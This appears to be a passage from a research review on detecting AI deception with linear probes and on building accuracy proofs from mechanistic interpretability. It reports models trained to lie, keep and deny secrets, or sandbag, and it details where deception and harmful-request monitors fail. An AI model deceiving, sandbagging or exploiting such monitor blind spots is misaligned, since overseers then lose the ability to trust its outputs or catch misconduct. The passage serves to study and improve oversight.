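A probe can also learn the wrong thing from correctly labeled data. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 when an answer is deceptive and −1 when it is honest. The second is 3 when the prompt mentions a secret and −3 when it doesn't. In the training data, every deceptive example mentions a secret and no honest example does. Both ways of training the probe then give weights proportional to (1, 3), because the examples differ only in that direction.

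| Example | First activation | Second activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, deceptive | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Familiar, honest | −1 | −3 | −10 |
| New, deceptive, no secret | 1 | −3 | −8 |
| New, honest, mentions a secret | −1 | 3 | 8 |

The probe is perfect on familiar examples but ranks the new ones backwards, even though the first activation still identifies deception correctly. Rescaling the two activations to the same size, as many researchers do before training, would give them equal weight. The new examples would then all score zero, which is no better than guessing.

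Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced a similar reversal in real language models. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but flip for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one and still fit the labels.

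Jayabahu rewarded the model Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely. The probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the information was still there and that the first probe's failure isn't evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labeled conversations with rivals, and it may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt, so its score doesn't show that the model used the information.

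Training on allies does not always cause a reversal. In another experiment, Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under different system prompts. When tested under one of those prompts, both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, so these results gave no reason to prefer either probe. But when both were tested on the same set of conversations with rivals under that prompt, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

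The accompanying feature can be something nobody thought to check. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested lie detectors that read numerical summaries of a model's text rather than the model's activations. The detectors had learned to recognize which model wrote a text, so they caught 89% of deceptive texts when the test mixed several models' writing, but only 2% when the researchers controlled for the model.

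### The 2025 deception probe

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built the best-known deception probe, for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They cut the last few words off true statements and placed each statement once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The statement's text was identical in both versions, so the probe could not learn to recognize particular false statements.

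They then tested the probe on longer scenarios. In one, the model plays a trader who acts on an illegal tip and then has to report to a manager. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Jayabahu, the AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, even though the probe was trained on unfinished facts.

The threshold was less dependable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set it to flag about 1% of ordinary responses, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code had calculated the threshold from individual token scores, not from the average score of each response as the original paper described. Correcting this reduced the share of deception caught in one set of roleplaying scenarios from 96% to 73.2%, but did not change the direction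 or the ranking.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a problem when deception is rare. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, a probe with the corrected rates would catch about 73 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The method also works less well on some other models. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated it on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes were nearly perfect on one unfamiliar dataset of only 54 examples, but the best of them had an AUC of only 0.706 on the roleplaying scenarios, compared with 0.964 for the original model. The probes may have scored better on the first dataset because it resembles the training data. In both, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same answer and differ only in the system prompt, while in the roleplaying scenarios the answers themselves differ.

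### Lies that a model learned in training

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested the same kind of probe on 31 models that had been told to lie. It did better on more capable models, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

They then trained 13 models to keep secrets. One behaves as though the user is female, for example by choosing feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers looked for the hidden belief in these models' written reasoning and discarded responses that showed no clear sign of it. They also retrained the probe for each model, so the main change from the earlier test was the kind of lie.

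| Lies | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, on many subjects | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Learned in training, about the model's own secret | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The ranking became worse but still contained some information. At the chosen threshold, however, the probe was hardly better than guessing.

Training the model to lie was probably not the main cause. When the researchers put the gender secret in the prompt of an unmodified model, the probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50. Another probe, trained on the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 when the secret was in the prompt, but its median fell to 0.65 on the models trained to have secrets. A probe can therefore fail because the subject of the lie is new or because the model has changed, and a test that combines the two doesn't show which one caused the failure.

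### Looking for directions that transfer

A probe can fail on new data because the activations no longer contain the information it needs or because the probe uses the wrong direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that the direction was the main problem in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

A probe trained on roleplaying scenarios had lower AUCs on some deception datasets than on others. It scored 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm its denial of insider trading, 0.706 on the model's first report about the trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging. New probes trained on each of these three datasets, using only the 100 directions with the most variance in the roleplaying activations, scored at least 0.869. Those directions therefore still contained information about deception in the new datasets.

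Next, they searched for a small set of these directions in which a probe trained only on roleplaying would transfer. They used labels from the new dataset to choose the directions but not to train the probe. Between 8 and 15 directions were usually enough. Choosing the same number by variance or by the weight the original probe gave them worked much less well on the two harder datasets.

A monitor's developers would not have labels from the new data, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction from the roleplaying examples at its two extremes. The model also rated how well the contrast between those extremes would apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 highest-rated directions.

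| Test data | All directions | Chosen from descriptions | Chosen with labels from the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. These results are promising, but they come from one model, one training set and two informative tests.

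Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose directions without using a deception dataset. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer the same questions while playing several characters, including a spin doctor, a cover-up operator, a whistleblower and a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which the averages varied most. The first direction cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. They did the same for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

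They then trained probes on just three of these directions and tested them across ten datasets, five for each behavior. For most pairs of datasets, a three-direction probe trained on one did better on the other than a probe that used the full activations. The gains were largest where the full-activation probes had transferred poorly. Accuracy fell for some pairs where those probes already transferred well, and in some tests on new examples from the training dataset.

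The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters. Probes transferred well within each cluster and poorly between them, although the persona directions helped. A single word such as "sycophancy" may therefore cover behaviors that a model represents differently. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each, so small differences in their results mean little.

### From short prompts to very long ones

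Google DeepMind has used probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used short prompts to train most of their probes and to choose the thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of which were ordinary code. The table shows error rates as percentages.

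| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Learned weighting (attention) | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest scores (20 heads) | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Highest average in a short window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Learned weighting, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

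Averaging fails because harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 9,900 harmless tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.89, even though the probe may have detected the harmful request.

Taking the highest score has the opposite problem, because a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise an alarm 0.1% of the time, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would raise one 59% of the time. The threshold would be far too low for long prompts even if nothing about the model's activations had changed.

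Among the probes trained only on short prompts, the best compromise averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues also had the probe pass uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a full language model. This combination had a lower overall error than either one alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

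The window-based probe solved the problem of input length but still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks reworded by another model. No probe or language model in the comparison was best on every kind of input.

### Moving a probe to a successor model

Developers regularly replace a model with a successor trained from it, and retraining every probe each time takes work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes for harmful requests could be reused. He trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, a chat model and a distilled model that had learned from reasoning written by a stronger model.

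The training data, XSTest, has 450 prompts and uses alarming words in both safe and unsafe requests. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless. This overlap makes it hard for a probe to succeed by recognizing words alone.

Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. In the successors, this direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC on XSTest barely moved. It was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

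A rotation of that size has only a modest effect on a probe's performance. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equal, round clouds of activations, an old probe at an angle θ to the new direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 35 degrees this is 82%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.85. The probes on the distilled models did better, keeping 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably into directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it could not affect the score.

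The probes did much worse on a new dataset, OR-Bench. Even on the base models, their AUC was only 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the text. Moving the probes to the successors again changed the AUC by only −0.015 to +0.053. Changing the prompts therefore affected the ranking much more than changing the model did.

The thresholds did not carry over between datasets. With a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. At the default threshold, where logistic regression assigns "safe" and "unsafe" equal probability, they caught 59% to 81%, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

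Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation rather than an independent judgment of each prompt, so some of the probes' apparent mistakes could be labeling errors. Even so, anyone who reuses a probe would need to measure its error rates again on the prompts it will receive.

### Why real examples are scarce

People can write harmful requests and agree on how to label them. Strategic deception is much harder to label, because it depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples that clearly meet this definition.

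Researchers can train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model may do this by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare such cases to a stick insect, which misleads predators without planning to.

A model may also write a lie for a character it is playing, as an author does, without deceiving the user. In one test, a prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has to tell the president whether it is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely reassured the president, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story.

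In other cases, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept saying so even when questioned. This was false, but it may not have been a lie, because Gemini may have believed it.

These problems affect the labels that researchers use to train and test detectors. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 200,000 examples of models answering truthfully or apparently lying. When another model reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed. The researchers then trained language models, rather than probes, to recognize lies. These detectors had an AUC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Similarity in wording and format predicted transfer better than the researchers'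 categories of lie did. The failure may come partly from the detectors and partly from labels that group together behaviors with little in common.

Labels based on a model's written reasoning can be clearer, but they miss any deception the model does not put into words. Cooney and colleagues point out a more general circularity, since showing that a model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that another method has already caught, and these may also be easier for a probe to detect.

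Developers can estimate a probe's false-alarm rate from ordinary use if the model is honest in nearly all of it. They can't estimate how often the probe would miss a capable model that was hiding its aims, because they have no verified examples. Even a large set of confirmed lies from tests might not give the right miss rate for actual use if a model could recognize a test and behave differently in it.

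## Proofs of accuracy built from a network's mechanism

Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently in tests than in use. A proof about the model's weights avoids this problem because it can cover inputs that nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* how to build such a proof from an account of how a network works. Their networks are tiny and only find the largest number in a short list, but the guarantees cover every possible list.

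### Turning an account into a guarantee

Each proof combines a computer program with a theorem. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number. The theorem, which people prove once, shows that for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

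Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy but can take far too long. A program that always returns zero is fast and gives a valid lower bound on accuracy, but the bound is useless. An account of the network's mechanism shows which cases a program can handle together, which makes it possible to prove a bound above zero in less time than running every input would take.

Where the account leaves part of the network unexplained, the program replaces that part with whatever values would reduce accuracy the most, rather than with averages or values from other inputs, as most circuit tests do. A mistaken account can therefore weaken the guarantee but never make it false.

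A compact proof compares the network's own answers with the correct ones, so unlike an error bound on a simplified description, it doesn't need a separate argument that the described behavior is good.

### The largest of K numbers

In the Max-of-K task, a transformer reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. Gross and colleagues mostly used K = 4, which gives about 16.8 million possible lists. They trained 151 networks, each with one attention head, no MLP block and a different random seed. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all lists.

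The head gives more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In the list 50, 40, 40, 40, the 50 therefore gets almost all the attention, but in 50, 49, 49, 49 it gets only about 53%.

This account allows a much shorter proof than checking every list. The head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the list, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful of them would alone. To show that the network is right on 50, 20, 31, 7, the program checks simpler lists such as 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. It needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, and there are fewer than 90,000 such combinations.

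Even shorter proofs bound parts of the network separately, which can make them less accurate. Suppose one part contributes y and another −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but adding the lowest value of each part gives −10, because the first is lowest when y is 0 and the second when y is 10. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the two minimums. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

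| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler lists | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with the correction | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The method that checks simpler lists saves more computation as the lists get longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For these lengths, the method guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, respectively, and took less than two minutes. Checking every list of 20 numbers would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

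### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variations on the shortest kind. To measure how much understanding each proof used, they counted the quantities that its account of the network left unexplained. The count was about 2³⁰ for the proof that checks every list and between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ for the shorter proofs. By this measure, shorter proofs used more understanding, but some of this relation is built in, because the count reflects how much the program has to check case by case.

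More faithful accounts also gave tighter guarantees. Many of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Networks whose attention scores were more strongly dominated by size tended to get higher guarantees from the same strategy. The relation was moderate, explaining 41% of the variation for the strategy where it was clearest.

Across all strategies, the trend reverses, and proofs that use more understanding give looser guarantees. These proofs are also shorter, and shorter proofs usually leave out more detail, so faithfulness has to be compared among proofs of similar length.

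### Leftovers without a pattern

The main obstacle to short proofs is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". After an account describes the clear patterns in a network's weights, the remainder looks like random noise. This noise may have only a tiny effect, but a proof has to show that the effect is tiny.

Suppose an error is the sum of 1,024 terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs have no pattern, the total is typically about 0.32 in magnitude. If we know only the size of each term, we have to allow for a total as large as 10.24. Adding up the actual terms would give the exact total, but a short proof is meant to avoid that work.

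The attention scores in Max-of-K come from multiplying four weight matrices. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and examined how much the product of the remainders could change the difference between two numbers' scores. The table shows the results from four methods.

| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and inspect every entry | 1.85 |
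| Multiply them, then use the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply together the most each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score. An error of 1.85 is too small to make the head score 49 above 50, but an error of 43 could outweigh a difference of six between two numbers. The method with an error of 2,732 is the fastest, but that error is more than six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so the method can't show which of two numbers the head scores higher.

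The third method assumes that every matrix stretches the error as much as it can, as do the bounds that multiply stretching factors across layers. Gross and colleagues found a better method that gave a bound of 5.67, but it still had to multiply some of the matrices together. A faster version that took one matrix at a time gave a bound of 97. Over all 151 networks, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 67.5% with the slower kind of method and 31.6% with the faster kind.

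They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors do not build up. If so, better interpretability alone would not make these proofs both short and tight.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

The guarantees for Max-of-K treat every list as equally likely. Suppose the program guarantees that a network is right on 95.3% of lists. If the lists come from another source, the density-ratio bound multiplies the remaining 4.7% by the largest factor by which any list becomes more likely. If no list becomes more than five times as likely, the network is right at least 76.5% of the time. If some lists become 22 times as likely, the guarantee could fall to zero.

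We can give a better guarantee when we know the new distribution. The network is right on every list in the groups the program certifies, however often those lists occur, so adding up their new probabilities gives a lower bound on accuracy. Gross and colleagues note that their method can do this for any distribution over valid lists. The new bound may be higher or lower than the original. Some of the short proofs count a list as a failure if its two largest numbers are too close together, which excluded about 6.9% of lists for one network. A distribution with many such lists would weaken such a guarantee even if the network handled them correctly.

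Reweighting cannot extend the proof to lists that contain 64 or have a fifth number, because the four-number networks cannot represent such lists. The guarantee also covers only one set of weights. The proof strategies worked on hundreds of networks, but the program has to run again for each network and after any further training. Gross and colleagues left the small differences between exact arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic computers use for later work.

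### Modular addition and permutations

The Max-of-K networks have no MLP blocks, which are harder to summarize. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied the MLP in small transformers that add two numbers, a and b, and return the remainder after division by 59. For each possible answer c, the MLP approximates the integral

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

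where φ runs from −π to π, s is k(a + b)/2, and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies the height of the curve at one value of φ, so adding up the neurons is like estimating an area with rectangles.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split off a part of the calculation that is easy to handle exactly. The slope of the remaining curve is never steeper than 2, so its height can't change by more than twice the distance from the point where a neuron measures it. Adding up these largest possible errors takes one pass through the neurons and covers every a, b and c at once. In the main network, the bounds were 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the true errors were 3% to 5%. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient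 way to include this in the bounds.

These bounds cover the MLP's approximation, not the accuracy of the whole network. The account also fits some networks better than others. It requires each neuron's input and output frequencies to match, and this held for every neuron in 100 of 151 networks.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, bounded the accuracy of whole networks. The networks' task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 possible pairs. The researchers' program builds an idealized network that exactly follows their explanation of how the real network works. Because the explanation is symmetric, a single run of the idealized network shows how far the right answer's score is above the wrong ones on every pair. The program then bounds how much the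 real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right.

The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. A program based on an earlier account of the same task gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that researchers had used to support the earlier account, but on a network that the account could not describe. The results again seemed to support the account, so the original results were weak evidence for it.

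However, the researchers may have turned a good account into a clumsy proof, so a guarantee of zero is not strong evidence against the account. Wu and colleagues therefore inspected the networks directly and found specific ways the weights departed from their account in 45 of the 100. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to choose between explanations because such proofs measure accuracy and simplicity together.

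### Larger networks and other guarantees

People wrote each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate writing them with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that shares one set of features across many layers. The proof would bound the error layer by layer, using stretching factors. Part of the new error at each layer arises because several features affect the same neuron, and the neuron's nonlinearity prevents us from treating their effects separately.

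The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They got useful bounds within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalizing interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. That should make the errors easier to bound, but the researchers still don't expect their current procedure to give a useful guarantee for the full model.

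Other researchers have proved properties besides accuracy. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in image classifiers and prove that each circuit's output stays close to the whole network's output throughout a region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a chosen one. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, must then show that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. For circuits found by ordinary sampling, tiny changes to the images could break the agreement with the network.

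This guarantee holds at every point in the region, so it covers shifts within the region without requiring a density ratio. But a new photograph will usually fall outside a small neighborhood of an old one. The guarantee also covers only the circuit's faithfulness, not the network's accuracy.

Even stating a useful theorem about a language model is difficult. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A model could be right on 99.9% of these prompts and wrong on every prompt a person would write. Nobody can write down the exact distribution of real prompts. The crosscoder proof avoids needing that distribution by aiming to bound the model's average error on its training data, but such a bound would not cover new text.

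The desired behavior is also hard to define. The correct answer in Max-of-K can be defined in one line of mathematics, but researchers still disagree about which model outputs count as deception. Gross and colleagues' method can use any formally defined score, including how well a model predicts text, but a model can predict text well and still be unsafe. If another model scored the answers, the proof would guarantee high scores from that model, even if some of those scores were mistaken.

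Even a suitable theorem would not remove the leftover errors. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of how such errors typically combine. This could give much tighter results for large networks, but the estimates might fail on inputs chosen to make the errors add up.
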